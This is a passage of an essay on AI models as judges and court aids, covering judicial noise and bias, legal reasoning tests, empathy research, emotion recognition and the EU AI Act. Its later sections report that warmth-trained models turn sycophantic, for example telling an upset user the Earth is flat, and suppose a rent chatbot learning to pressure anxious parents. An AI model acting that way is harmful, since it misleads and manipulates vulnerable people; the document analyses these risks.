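Changes in AI models are especially a problem for courts, because an appeal may come long after the first decision. Suttle and Lillis had to use Gemini 3.1 Pro in their later trials because Gemini 3 Pro was no longer available. A court reviewing an AI ruling a year later might be unable to run the system that produced it. A court could avoid this by keeping its own copy of a downloadable model, but in Suttle and Lillis's trials such models did not resist skilled advocates as well as the best commercial ones.

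A model may not be able to recognise an open question on its own. Scher (2026), in *Beyond Words*, asked GPT-4 Turbo whether the legal texts in eight cases from a US federal appeals court were ambiguous, and its answer differed from the court's in half of them. Eight cases are very few, and the model is several generations old. But any plan to let AI handle clear cases and pass unclear ones to a person needs someone or something to sort them first.

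### Good reasoning and correct predictions

Human rights cases are a harder test of legal reasoning, because courts often weigh a right against a public interest. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on recent freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The court asks whether the state interfered with the right and, if so, whether the interference was allowed by law, had a legitimate aim and was necessary in a democratic society. GPT-5.4 had to work through the facts of each case and predict whether the court had found a violation.

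Three senior law students compared its reasoning with the court's and rated how thoroughly it dealt with each step, giving 0 for a missing step and up to 5 for a complete one. The researchers tried three kinds of instruction on 22 cases:

| Instructions to GPT-5.4 | Average thoroughness | Predictions that matched the court |
|---|---|---|
| Basic task only | 3.95 | 18 of 22 |
| The steps as written by a legal expert | 4.45 | 17 of 22 |
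| The steps as GPT-5.4 derived them from the court's own guide | 4.22 | 17 of 22 |
| *No model: always answer "violation"* | – | 17 of 22 |

The expert's instructions improved the reasoning but not the predictions. In every condition, GPT-5.4 did about as well as someone always guessing, without reading the cases, that the state had lost. Its reasoning scored almost the same for thoroughness when the prediction was right (4.27) as when it was wrong (4.20).

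There could easily be a modest connection that these numbers don't show, because the court found no violation in only about five of the 22 cases and most of the ratings were near the top of the scale. The test was also unlike a real hearing. GPT-5.4 received the facts as the court had set them out after hearing both sides, which made the task easier, but it did not receive the parties' arguments, which sometimes settled a point. Some of the judgments were published before the model's training cutoff, so they may have been in its training data.

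The students found the reasoning weakest at the last step, where the court weighs the interference against the reasons for it. In one case, a Turkish prisoner had been denied printed material. The European court accepted that staff could not reasonably check large numbers of printouts and photocopies for hidden messages, and held that the restriction was proportionate. GPT-5.4 missed this practical consideration. On whether the restriction was lawful, it wrote that the facts "strongly" supported a finding against the state, but never made that finding.

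A reader who saw only GPT-5.4's text might not notice these weaknesses, because the text nearly always included the right steps and never cited a nonexistent paragraph of the facts. Other models were not much help in spotting them either. When Raina and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro rate the same answers, the models' thoroughness ratings agreed with one another more than the students' did, but were only weakly related to the students' average. A court that used one model to check another's reasoning could mistake this agreement for accuracy.

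GPT-5.4 is the newest model these researchers tested as a judge, and none of them tested GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5. Newer models may well decide more consistently when the order of the arguments changes, since the larger commercial models in Suttle and Lillis's trials already did better than most of the small ones. There is less reason to expect greater ability alone to make them balance law and justice. GPT-5 was formalist on choice of law and made no mistakes, so its formalism did not come from misunderstanding the law.

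## Whether judges' departures from rules are wisdom or error

In several experiments, language models followed the law more strictly than human judges did. Whether this makes the models better or worse than judges depends on why judges depart from rules. They may be sparing someone an injustice that the lawmaker never intended, or reacting to something that should not matter. Researchers have found good evidence that irrelevant factors affect judges, although one of the most famous results is much weaker than people often think.

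### Two judges in one building

Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, analysed 140,000 asylum decisions by 225 US immigration judges over four and a half years. In Miami's immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Half of the Miami judges granted asylum to Colombians either less than half as often as the court's average or more than one and a half times as often.

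A clerk assigns the cases at random. If these two judges saw similar mixes of applicants, they would have given opposite answers to at least 83 of every 100 Colombians. Chance differences between their caseloads could explain some of the gap, but hardly most of it.

Success rates also varied with the judge's gender and earlier career, neither of which affects whether an applicant faces persecution. They varied with the quality of the applicant's lawyer too, but that is a different problem, since a good lawyer can bring out facts that a judge ought to know.

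Grant rates can reveal only some of the disagreement between judges. Two judges who each grant 40% of claims look consistent, even if they would grant the claims of entirely different people. Researchers have to give several judges the same case to detect this.

### Sentencing with dice

Experienced judges who read the same shoplifting file reached decisions ranging from acquittal to 15 months in prison, according to *Blind or Biased?*, Englich's (2006) review of her own and others' experiments. For a rape case, decisions ranged from acquittal to five and a half years. The judges had the relevant passages of the penal code in front of them and considered the files realistic and complete.

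One cause of such differences is anchoring, the tendency of people's numerical judgements to move towards a number they have just considered. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) tested this with numbers that carried no information. The case involved an invented defendant who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. In one experiment, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, and were told that the number had been picked at random. In another, junior lawyers determined the demand by throwing dice that the researchers had loaded to give a three or a nine.

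In both experiments, people who saw the higher number gave higher sentences. Yet 79% of the dice-throwers said the number was irrelevant to their decision. Englich reports that experienced judges in this line of research were just as biased as junior lawyers, but more certain of their sentences.

Unlike a dice throw, a real prosecutor's demand gives a judge some information about how serious a case is, so court records in which sentences follow prosecutors' demands are weak evidence of anchoring. But judges in related experiments also moved towards a sentence proposed by a first-year computer science student, and towards one shouted by a heckler in the courtroom. A sentence suggested by an AI system could plausibly have the same effect, even on a judge who has a low opinion of the system.

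### The hungry judges

People who want more AI in courts often cite *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), a study of 1,112 rulings by eight judges in Israeli parole hearings. A snack and a lunch break divided each judge's day into three sessions. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and nearly none by the end, and the share returned to about 65% after the break. The researchers suggested that tired judges fall back on the easier decision, which is to leave the prisoner where he is.

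This conclusion holds only if the order of cases is unrelated to their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, interviewed lawyers, a parole judge and others involved, and concluded that the two were related. Chatziathanasiou (2022) recounts in *Beware the Lure of Narratives* that boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break and usually heard prisoners without a lawyer last. Those prisoners succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. This order would make the success rate fall before a break even if hunger had no effect.

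Differences in legal representation cannot explain the whole drop, however. Even if every prisoner at the start of a session had a lawyer and none at the end did, the difference in their success rates would produce a fall of only 20 percentage points. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they took lawyers into account, but did not say whether it shrank.

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, found another possible cause. Granting a request took 7.4 minutes on average and refusing one took 5.2. A judge with six minutes left before lunch, who could tell roughly how long a case would take from the thickness of its file, would start a short case but leave a long one until after the break. Refusals would then pile up at the end of sessions and grants at the beginning, even if she decided every case correctly. Glöckner simulated a judge like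 this and got a decline similar in size and shape to the real one. When he removed her ability to guess the length of the next case, the drop was only about 15%, and it arose from how the original researchers had trimmed their data. His explanation therefore depends on judges or their staff having some advance hint about the next case, which Danziger and colleagues deny.

Two of the original researchers have since studied the same courts with other colleagues and new data. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) examined 804 rulings and found a smaller drop, from 60% to around 30%. The presence of lawyers did not seem to explain the drop, and they found little sign that judges' time management was the main cause. Officials also told them that the prison service had set the order of cases at random, which contradicts the earlier interviews.

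Chatziathanasiou's conclusion that there is no hungry judge effect now looks too strong, as does the original claim. The order of cases probably had some effect, though much smaller than the famous figures, and nobody has shown that hunger caused it. Chatziathanasiou's warning against using the study to promote AI is more convincing, because the study makes courts look worse than they are, and almost any AI would look good by comparison. He has similar doubts about studies linking harsh rulings to hot weather or lost sleep, but considers the research on judges' political ideology much more robust.

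### Noise and bias

The asylum figures and the identical shoplifting file show noise, or variation in judgements, whereas bias is a tendency to err in one direction. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, popularised the distinction in *Noise* (2021).

Suppose five judges in each of three courts separately sentence the same burglar, and that the right sentence is 12 months.

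| | Sentences in months | Average | Bias | Noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court A | 6, 9, 12, 15, 18 | 12 | 0 | 4.2 | 18 |
| Court B | 15, 15, 15, 15, 15 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Court C | 9, 12, 15, 18, 21 | 15 | 3 | 4.2 | 27 |

Bias here is the court's average minus 12. Noise is the standard deviation, which measures how far the judges typically fall from their own court's average. To get the mean squared error, take each sentence's distance from 12, square it and average the results. The three measures are connected:

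mean squared error = bias² + noise²

For Court C, the total is 9 + 18 = 27. Court A is right on average, but only one of its judges gives the right sentence. Court B behaves like a perfectly consistent machine that is slightly too harsh. By this measure, such a machine does better than Court A if its bias is below 4.2 months.

An outsider can measure noise without knowing the right sentence, by comparing the judges with one another. This comparison would show that Courts A and C are equally noisy. To measure bias, the outsider would have to know that the right sentence is 12, and in real cases people disagree about what the right sentence is. A court that replaced its judges with a model could therefore easily prove that it had reduced noise, without knowing whether it had added more bias than it removed.

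### Sympathy as correction or favouritism

In the war-crimes appeal, a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant influenced judges but not GPT-4o. *Cyber-U* (Norton and Rapoport, 2025), a conversation between a US bankruptcy judge and a law professor, quotes a newspaper columnist who thought this showed either judges' "manifest fallibility" or their "superior wisdom".

Posner and Saran lean towards seeing these departures as wisdom. They write that the judges' "apparent weakness" is "actually a strength", because people can depart from rules that would produce bad outcomes. They also point out that GPT-4o decided much as law students did. They argue that unless students are better judges than professionals, GPT-4o must be worse than the professionals.

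That argument assumes that whatever judges learn on the job makes them better. Some of it surely does, but in the anchoring experiments, experience made judges more confident without making them less biased. Students might also follow precedent more closely because they have just been taught to, which would be weak evidence of who gives the defendant a fairer hearing.

The less flattering reading is that judges favour people they like. On this reading, a defendant who is well-spoken, or who reminds the judge of her nephew, gets the benefit of the doubt when someone equally deserving does not. Both readings predict that sympathetic defendants will do better on average. The experiment using the war-crimes appeal varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed, but did not separately vary whether applying the law to him would be unjust, so it cannot show which reading is right.

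### Evidence that could tell them apart

A better experiment would vary the woman's reason for missing court and her manner independently. The law would again ban bail for anyone who has recently missed a court date. In half of the files, she would have missed hers because her son was in hospital, and in the other half because she forgot. In half of each group she would come across as warm, and in the rest as surly. Judges who bend the rule for the hospital visit, whatever her manner, are responding to a fact that bears on whether the ban is just in her case, while those who bend it for her warmth, whatever her reason, are showing favouritism. Real judges would probably do some of both, and the experiment would show how much.

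People will disagree about whether some facts should affect a sentence. Remorse, for instance, may be a good reason for leniency or merely something that confident speakers perform well. But no moral theory makes a throw of the dice relevant to a shoplifter's sentence, so at least some of the variation in human judging is error.

Another test is whether other judges would make the same departure. If nine out of ten judges, reading the file separately, would release the woman despite the ban, the reason is probably something in her case, but if only one would, the reason may be something about that judge. Miami's asylum decisions do badly on this test because they vary so much from judge to judge.

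Judges who agree with each other may still be wrong, because they can share a prejudice. They can also make the same mistake, as when anchoring on a high number raised sentences across the group. A judge who disagrees with colleagues may be the first to notice that a rule is unjust. Comparing judges' decisions can show that a departure from a rule is not just noise, but someone still has to ask whether the fact behind it deserves weight.

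A judge who departs from a rule can also explain why. If she says "I released her because her son was in hospital", a higher court can check that claim, and she has committed herself to treating the next parent in that position the same way. A vague reason such as "She seemed a decent sort" commits her to very little. Written reasons are imperfect evidence of what moved the judge, though. The lawyers who threw dice could have sincerely explained their sentences without mentioning the dice. So reasons are more useful for testing whether a departure is justified than for discovering its cause.

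Some judges follow the rule and criticise it openly. Norton, the bankruptcy judge, says if the law and evidence compel her to create a bad precedent, she will "hold [her] nose and do it". She may add a footnote explaining that a higher court's ruling binds her, for example on cancelling student loans, and urging that court to reconsider. This keeps the law predictable and puts the problem before people with the authority to fix it, but the person in front of her still loses. She also says she would probably announce such a decision in court instead of writing an opinion. That may limit the damage to later cases, but it leaves a less detailed record for anyone trying to learn from the case.

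### Consistency and mercy

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein argue that noise is a serious injustice which organisations miss because they examine decisions one at a time. Errors in opposite directions do not cancel out. It does not help a burglar who gets 18 months in Court A that another judge would have given him six. They recommend giving several people the same case to measure how much they disagree, and combining independent judgements. They accept that some ways of reducing noise cost too much or introduce new errors.

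Consistency also helps people who never go to trial. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues point out that most disputes can settle when both sides can predict what a court would do. To make asylum decisions more consistent, they recommend better training and more effective, independent appeals rather than quotas. Under a quota, two judges could grant asylum at the same rate but still choose different people, and a judge could feel pushed to refuse a good claim because she had already filled her quota.

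*Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, from Washington University in St. Louis, reports that Stephen Legomsky, an immigration law scholar, warned against drastic responses to the asylum figures. One reason for such caution is that pressure on judges to match the average can turn into pressure to please whoever is watching the figures. Posner and Saran count judges' differing philosophies among their strengths, and they are partly right. When two courts read a law differently, each has to defend its reading, and a higher court can learn from the results before choosing. But disagreement improves the law only if someone notices and resolves it, and the Colombian applicants in Miami saw no such benefit from being sent to one judge instead of another.

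Mercy is harder to reconcile with consistency than equity is. Equity corrects a rule in line with its purpose, so every similar case should get the same correction. A merciful judge gives someone less punishment than the law rightly demands. Defenders of mercy can say that it is a gift, so nobody who is refused it has been wronged. That may be true of a private creditor who forgives one debt and collects another, but it is less convincing when the state punishes people, because a prisoner who drew a stern judge can fairly ask why mercy should depend on which judge he got.

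Still, someone who cares about mercy could reasonably prefer Court A to Court B. Mean squared error treats six months too few as just as bad as six months too many. If we count only undeserved time in prison, Court A's five sentences add up to 9 excess months and Court B's to 15, so the noisy court is better. Choosing between them requires a view on how much worse it is to punish someone too much than too little.

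### One mistake in every court

Replacing many judges with one model also changes how errors are distributed. Suppose a new eviction law is easy to misread, and each of 100 judges independently has a one-in-ten chance of getting it wrong. On average, about a tenth of the affected tenants will lose their homes unlawfully. If a single model with the same chance of error decides every case, the expected number of unlawful evictions is the same, but there is a one-in-ten chance that every affected tenant will lose their home unlawfully.

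The mistake may also be harder to notice. A tenant who loses before one of the ten mistaken judges can point to rulings by the other ninety, and the conflict gives a higher court a reason to step in. If one model decides every case, there are no conflicting rulings. Averaging the sentences of five independent judges as varied as those in Court A would cut the noise from 4.2 months to about 1.9, because their errors partly cancel. Asking the same model five times would not help much, because all five answers would share whatever bias it has.

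Supporters of AI can reply that human judges share errors too, and that a model's errors are easier to fix. Engineers can correct a model everywhere at once, whereas retraining 100 judges takes years. This is a real advantage, but officials can leave a known error in place, as they did with Robodebt.

Using models from several companies would help only if they made different mistakes, and models trained on much the same text may not. A court could instead send a random sample of cases to human judges who had not seen the model's answer. Each case would need several judges, because a single judge who disagreed with the model might be wrong.

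## Whether AI should have emotional and social competence

A judge who bends a rule for a mother whose son was in hospital is responding to a person as well as to a legal text. People often call this empathy, and they disagree about whether an AI system in a court should have anything like it. Some of the disagreement comes from the word itself, which covers at least four abilities:

- recognising what someone feels, such as noticing that a witness is frightened
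- predicting how someone will react, for instance to a question or a bail condition
- responding in a fitting tone
- caring about someone, which means wanting things to go well for them and being moved to act on it

A person can have some of these abilities without the others. A skilled fraudster recognises loneliness, predicts what will flatter and speaks kindly, without caring what happens to the victim. Psychologists often divide empathy differently. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) distinguishes sharing someone's feelings, taking their perspective and feeling concern for them. Dividing empathy by task is more useful for courts, because a court could give some tasks to a machine and keep others for people.

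### What a judge needs each ability for

Suppose the woman at the bail hearing answers every question in one or two words. A magistrate who recognises that she is frightened can slow down and ask again, instead of treating her as evasive. Predicting how she will behave helps the court set conditions, because a curfew is no use if she will obviously break it the next time her son is ill. The magistrate's tone affects how much she tells the court and whether she understands its orders.

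It is less clear that a judge has to care. Terry Maroney, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, has spent much of her career on this question. Her paper *The Persistent Cultural Script of Judicial Dispassion* describes the traditional ideal that a good judge feels no emotion or puts it aside. Sonia Sotomayor expressed this ideal at her 2009 US Supreme Court confirmation hearings, in reply to an accusation that she was too "empathetic", according to Vanderbilt University's *An angry judge can be a good judge* (2013). Maroney thinks the ideal is wrong about human nature, because emotion does not always lead to bias or sloppy thinking. In a later synthesis of her work, she argues that judges should regulate their emotions rather than try to eliminate them. A judge can examine an emotion, then accept it, change it or live with it.

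Maroney's main example is anger, which she calls "the quintessentially judicial emotion" because it involves seeing a wrong, blaming someone for it and wanting to punish them. A judge may feel it when she reads that a landlord cut off a family's heating in January to force them out, and her anger may keep her attention on what he did. But she may also be angry with a lawyer who arrived late, and take it out on his client. In *Judicial Emotion as Vice or Virtue* (2020), Maroney approaches such cases through Aristotle's view that a good-tempered person gets angry with the right people, for the right reasons and for the right length of time. Anger at the landlord could meet that standard, unlike anger at the client.

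Maroney gives good reasons not to ask human judges to behave like machines, but it is less clear that a machine would need feelings to do a judge's work. Seeing a wrong, assigning blame and choosing a punishment are judgements that a system might make without getting angry. A judge can also treat people fairly out of duty, and no litigant wants a judge who cares more about the other side. Caring perhaps matters most at the end of a long list of cases, when nobody is checking and only concern for the person in front of her would make a judge reread the file. A machine does not get tired, so it may not need that motive, but something else must make it look for facts that nobody has pointed out.

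### Emotional intelligence tests

Language models do well when feelings are described in writing. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models, including ChatGPT-o1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, five multiple-choice tests psychologists had designed for people. Each model took every test ten times. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the model must choose whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. In another, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before an important meeting, and the model must choose from five ways to respond.

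| What the test asks for | Models' average | People's average |
|---|---|---|
| The emotion an event is likely to cause | 78% | 60% |
| The mix of emotions in a longer story | 85% | 67% |
| The most effective action for someone in a distressing situation | 78% | 52% |
| Helpful ways to think about one's own setback at work | 86% | 56% |
| The best response to another person's emotion at work | 75% | 45% |

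Overall, the models averaged 81% and people 56%. These written tests cover recognising feelings, predicting them and choosing a response. They do not measure whether the test-taker cares about the people described.

The human scores come from the studies that first validated the tests, and most of those participants were students. Experts or psychological theories determined the correct answers, so a high score means agreeing with them. The models may also have seen some of the published questions during training. Memory is unlikely to fully explain their scores, though, because ChatGPT-4 also wrote new tests that 467 people found about as hard overall as the originals. Difficulty differed more on individual tests, and on one of them people scored 93% on ChatGPT-4's version and 69% on the original.

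A bigger problem for courts is that the test questions describe everything that matters in a few sentences. A witness's account may be incomplete or contradictory, and she may be hiding the feeling that would explain why. Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may not capture such situations. Their study also left out the part of one test battery that covers recognising emotions from nonverbal cues.

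### The same reply with a different label

People's reactions to a kind reply depend on who they think wrote it. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. In the first, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply. An AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that another participant was writing it and told the rest that an AI was.

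Participants rated the replies as more empathic when they thought a person had written them. The difference in the first study was 0.34 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen "human" reply would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen "AI" reply about 60% of the time. In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, Zhao (2025) repeated the experiment with a newer model and 272 usable participants and found a somewhat larger difference of 0.47 standard deviations.

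Across the nine studies, most of the label's effect came from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. Zhao also found a clear difference for sharing feelings and caring, while the difference for understanding was smaller and not statistically significant. People seem fairly willing to accept that a machine has understood them, but they discount its claims to care.

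People often rate AI replies higher than human ones even when the replies are accurately labelled. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, found that outside readers rated AI replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, even when they knew which replies came from AI. Wenger and colleagues let people choose whether to get each reply from a human or an AI. In three experiments, people chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, yet they rated the AI replies as more empathic and said those replies made them feel more heard.

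The quality of the human replies explains much of that gap. In one experiment, undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies on request for 20 invented situations, and the AI replies scored 0.83 points higher for empathy on a seven-point scale. In another, which used human replies selected for their quality, the AI's advantage was only 0.18 points. The ratings also measure how empathetic a reply seems to a reader, which is little evidence of whether the person or AI that wrote it would notice a problem that had not been mentioned.

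These results are a problem for a judge who wants a model to soften a letter refusing someone's claim. The letter might read better, but Rubin and colleagues found that people valued a supposedly human reply less when they suspected that AI had helped with it. Hiding the model's role would be dishonest, and the claimant's suspicion alone could undo the benefit of the softer wording. Being heard by a person may also matter in itself, however good the model's wording is.

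### Reading emotion from faces

Some companies sell systems that they say can read emotions from faces and voices. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) challenge the assumption behind these systems that a person's facial movements readily reveal how they feel. They write that this assumption already influences legal judgments. They reviewed more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, and concluded that nobody can confidently infer anger from a scowl or happiness from a smile.

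One reason is that people express the same emotion in different ways. According to Lisa Feldman Barrett in The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019), people scowl only about 25% of the time when they are angry. People also scowl when they aren't angry, for example when they are concentrating or didn't hear a question.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 witnesses, 100 are angry, and 25 of those scowl. Of the other 900, 90 also scowl. A system that treats every scowl as anger would flag 115 witnesses, of whom only 25 are angry, and would miss the other 75 angry ones. Better cameras would not help, because the system already detects every scowl correctly.

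Actors also vary in how they express the same emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 kinds of emotion. The actors' facial poses were even moderately reliable and specific only for fear, happiness and surprise. People also interpreted the photographs differently when they could see the scenario.

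Cultural differences also make emotions harder to judge, especially in asylum hearings, where judges often assess people who grew up far away. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence that the Hadza, a semi-nomadic people in Tanzania, read emotions in faces in a universal way. The results fitted the idea that people learn from their culture what facial movements mean. A system trained on faces from one country could therefore present its misreading of an applicant from another as a measurement.

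Schlegel and colleagues cite work that found automatic emotion recognition is now about as accurate as people. This does not answer the objection, because researchers commonly measure accuracy against labels from human observers, and a system can match those labels perfectly while being wrong about what the person felt.

The objection also applies to judges who trust their own reading of a witness's face. But a judge can ask the witness why she is smiling and consider what she has just said. A system that combined video with the transcript might use some of the same context. The evidence is strongest against drawing conclusions from the face alone, as a system that scores video for "anger" or "remorse" would do.

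### Reasons to withhold it

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made an influential case for keeping machines out of such work in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and fitting them into stock replies. If a user mentioned her mother, the program might prompt her to say more about her family. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build it for months and knew it was only a program, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room.

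Weizenbaum accepted that computers could make judicial decisions and might sometimes get them right, but held that nobody ought to give them the task. In his view, a computer's concerns are alien to ours because it has not had a childhood, a body or a family, so it would always decide on grounds that no human being should accept. When another computer scientist, John McCarthy, asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, Weizenbaum called the question a "monstrous obscenity". If he is right, models should not be given the task however well they score on emotional intelligence tests.

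Weizenbaum's argument is hard to apply to every task in a court. A machine doesn't need human experience to calculate the deadline for an appeal. The argument has more force for sentencing, but human judges also decide on unacceptable grounds, as when a throw of the dice influenced the sentences they gave. Anyone who accepts the argument has to explain why a basis for a decision that is alien to humans is worse than a bad but familiar one. Weizenbaum's best answer may be that judging someone is partly a way of showing them respect, which a machine cannot do even when its decision is right.

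The ELIZA story also supports a more practical worry, that people may trust a system because it sounds as if it is on their side. This applies even to systems that only assist. *Tool or Companion?*, a 2026 paper on psychological harm from conversational AI, describes how users come to mistake simulated empathy for real emotional responsiveness. A tenant might confide in a court's friendly chatbot as she would in her lawyer, and tell it things that damage her case. But the chatbot belongs to the court, whereas her lawyer has a duty to keep what she says secret and act in her interests.

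Emotional competence also makes manipulation easier. For example, a housing agency might use a chatbot to agree repayment plans with tenants who are behind on their rent. If the developers train it to get as many agreements as possible, it could learn that anxious parents sign sooner when it mentions their children. The developers might not intend this or even know about it. A pushy human official could use the same trick, but the chatbot would use it on every anxious parent who owed the agency rent.

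### Warmth and accuracy

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports a University of Oxford experiment which suggests that a warm tone can also make a model less accurate. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, with more validating language and expressions of empathy, and told it to keep the meaning and the facts the same. They then fine-tuned (further trained) five existing models on the new replies, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o.

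The researchers tested the original and warm versions of each model on questions with clear answers, covering medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The original versions got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions made more mistakes on all four tasks, and the largest increase was 8.6 percentage points, on medical questions.

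The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. In one example, a user who is feeling down asks whether the Earth is flat and says he thinks it is. The original model corrects him, while the warm one sympathises and tells him he is right. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
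|---|---|
| The question only | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

According to the paper's abstract, error rates rose by 10 to 30 points, well above the 7.4-point average for plain questions. That average is still large for a change meant to affect only style. The change raised each task's error rate by about 60% on average.

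Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from Llama-8b on one test, so the training had not generally damaged them. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only slightly, to 7.0 points.

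The researchers also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning itself was not the problem. The researchers accept that the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways, but warmth is the most plausible cause.

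Telling a model to be warm, without further training, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. When users stated a wrong belief, the instruction lowered accuracy by up to 14 points in one model and up to 12 in another. A court that adds "be kind and supportive" to a chatbot's instructions should therefore test how this affects the chatbot's answers.

All five models date from 2024, and companies may now have better ways to make a model both warm and accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding both qualities together in training, or training on examples in which someone disagrees kindly but honestly, as a good therapist would. They did not test either method. The problem has also appeared outside the laboratory, when an update to GPT-4o's personality made the model too agreeable and OpenAI reversed it.

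### What an aid misses without it

Withholding emotional competence from AI has drawbacks too. Suppose a witness in a domestic violence case says, "It was fine. He always told me it was fine." A system with no grasp of fear could summarise this as "The witness stated that it was fine." The summary matches her words but reverses what she probably meant. A judge with forty summaries to read might never check the transcript.

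People without a lawyer have even more to lose. A woman might send the court a nine-page letter, mostly about who bought the sofa, and mention near the end that her former husband now waits outside her office most evenings. She may not know that this could entitle her to a protective order. To notice this detail, the system has to predict how his waiting there would make someone feel, and recognise that someone used to being afraid may mention it only in passing.

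Applying some areas of law requires knowledge of feelings. English law, for example, makes it an offence to put people in fear of violence through a course of conduct. An AI system without knowledge of what frightens people could not even list the relevant facts for a judge.

The case for a warm tone is weaker. Kind wording may help a distressed person keep reading, and the ratings of AI replies suggest that models can write this way. But those experiments measured how people felt about a reply, and none tested whether a litigant understood her position better or took the right next step.

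The warm models made the most mistakes when users were both upset and wrong, and the litigants who would most welcome a gentle reply could easily be both. A tenant might write, "I can't sleep for worry. I think I have 28 days to reply to this eviction notice." If she really has 14 and the model reassures her, she could miss the deadline and lose her home.

A court could reduce the risk by preventing the language model's tone from affecting the answer. A program could apply the rule to the date on the notice to calculate the deadline, and the model would only put the result into words. The court could then check automatically that every reply contained the correct date. This would work only for questions that a program can answer by applying a fixed rule, such as those about deadlines and fees.

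### Limits on use

It may be impossible to withhold all emotional competence from a language model, because people constantly write about grief, jealousy and embarrassment, and a model that predicts text well has to learn a good deal about them. Schlegel and colleagues note that models give answers consistent with psychological knowledge although nobody trained them specifically on it. They also say this ability may grow as models get better at language in general.

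Tone is much easier to control. The cold models in the Oxford experiment wrote neutrally and lost little or no accuracy, so a court that wants a plain-spoken assistant can have one. This training probably did not remove what the models had learned about feelings, though the researchers did not test for that. A neutral tone could even hide a system's ability to recognise feelings from users, because the system may respond to someone's distress without showing that it is doing so.

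For these reasons, limiting what a court does with each ability is more practical than building a system without any of them. A court could let an AI aid flag a passage in which a witness seems afraid, as long as the aid quotes the passage and leaves the interpretation to the judge. The court could forbid using the aid to score anyone's honesty or remorse. It could also forbid developers from training a system on how many people settle or withdraw their claims, which would remove one incentive to manipulate them.

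The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines an emotion recognition system as one intended to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes bodily and behavioural characteristics such as the face and voice. Since February 2025, the Act has banned the use of AI to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, it classes emotion recognition as high-risk and allows it under strict conditions, unless another law forbids it. Whoever uses such a system must tell the people exposed to it, unless the law permits the system for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes.

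The table applies these rules to four possible uses in a court.

| Use | Treatment under the emotion recognition rules |
|---|---|
| A camera system infers whether the court's clerks are bored or angry at work | Banned, unless for medical or safety reasons |
| A camera system infers whether a defendant is angry | High-risk, if other law allows it |
| Software notes that a witness smiled, without inferring a feeling | Not covered |
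| A language model infers from a litigant's letter that she is afraid | Not covered, because a letter's wording is not biometric data |

The Act's preamble justifies the ban partly on scientific grounds similar to Barrett's, including the limited reliability of these systems and the difficulty of applying them across cultures and situations. It also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education. Both reasons apply at least as strongly to defendants, who can hardly refuse to be filmed and may lose their liberty. Yet the ban protects court clerks, as employees, but not defendants.

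The exclusion of text is easier to defend scientifically, since models handle written descriptions of feelings much better than anyone can read a face. But it means that the emotion recognition rules do not cover a chatbot that detects a tenant's anxiety from her messages and uses it to get her signature. The chatbot might fall under a separate ban in the Act on purposefully manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The tenant would have to show that the agency's chatbot met that description, and she would probably remember only that it was kind to her.

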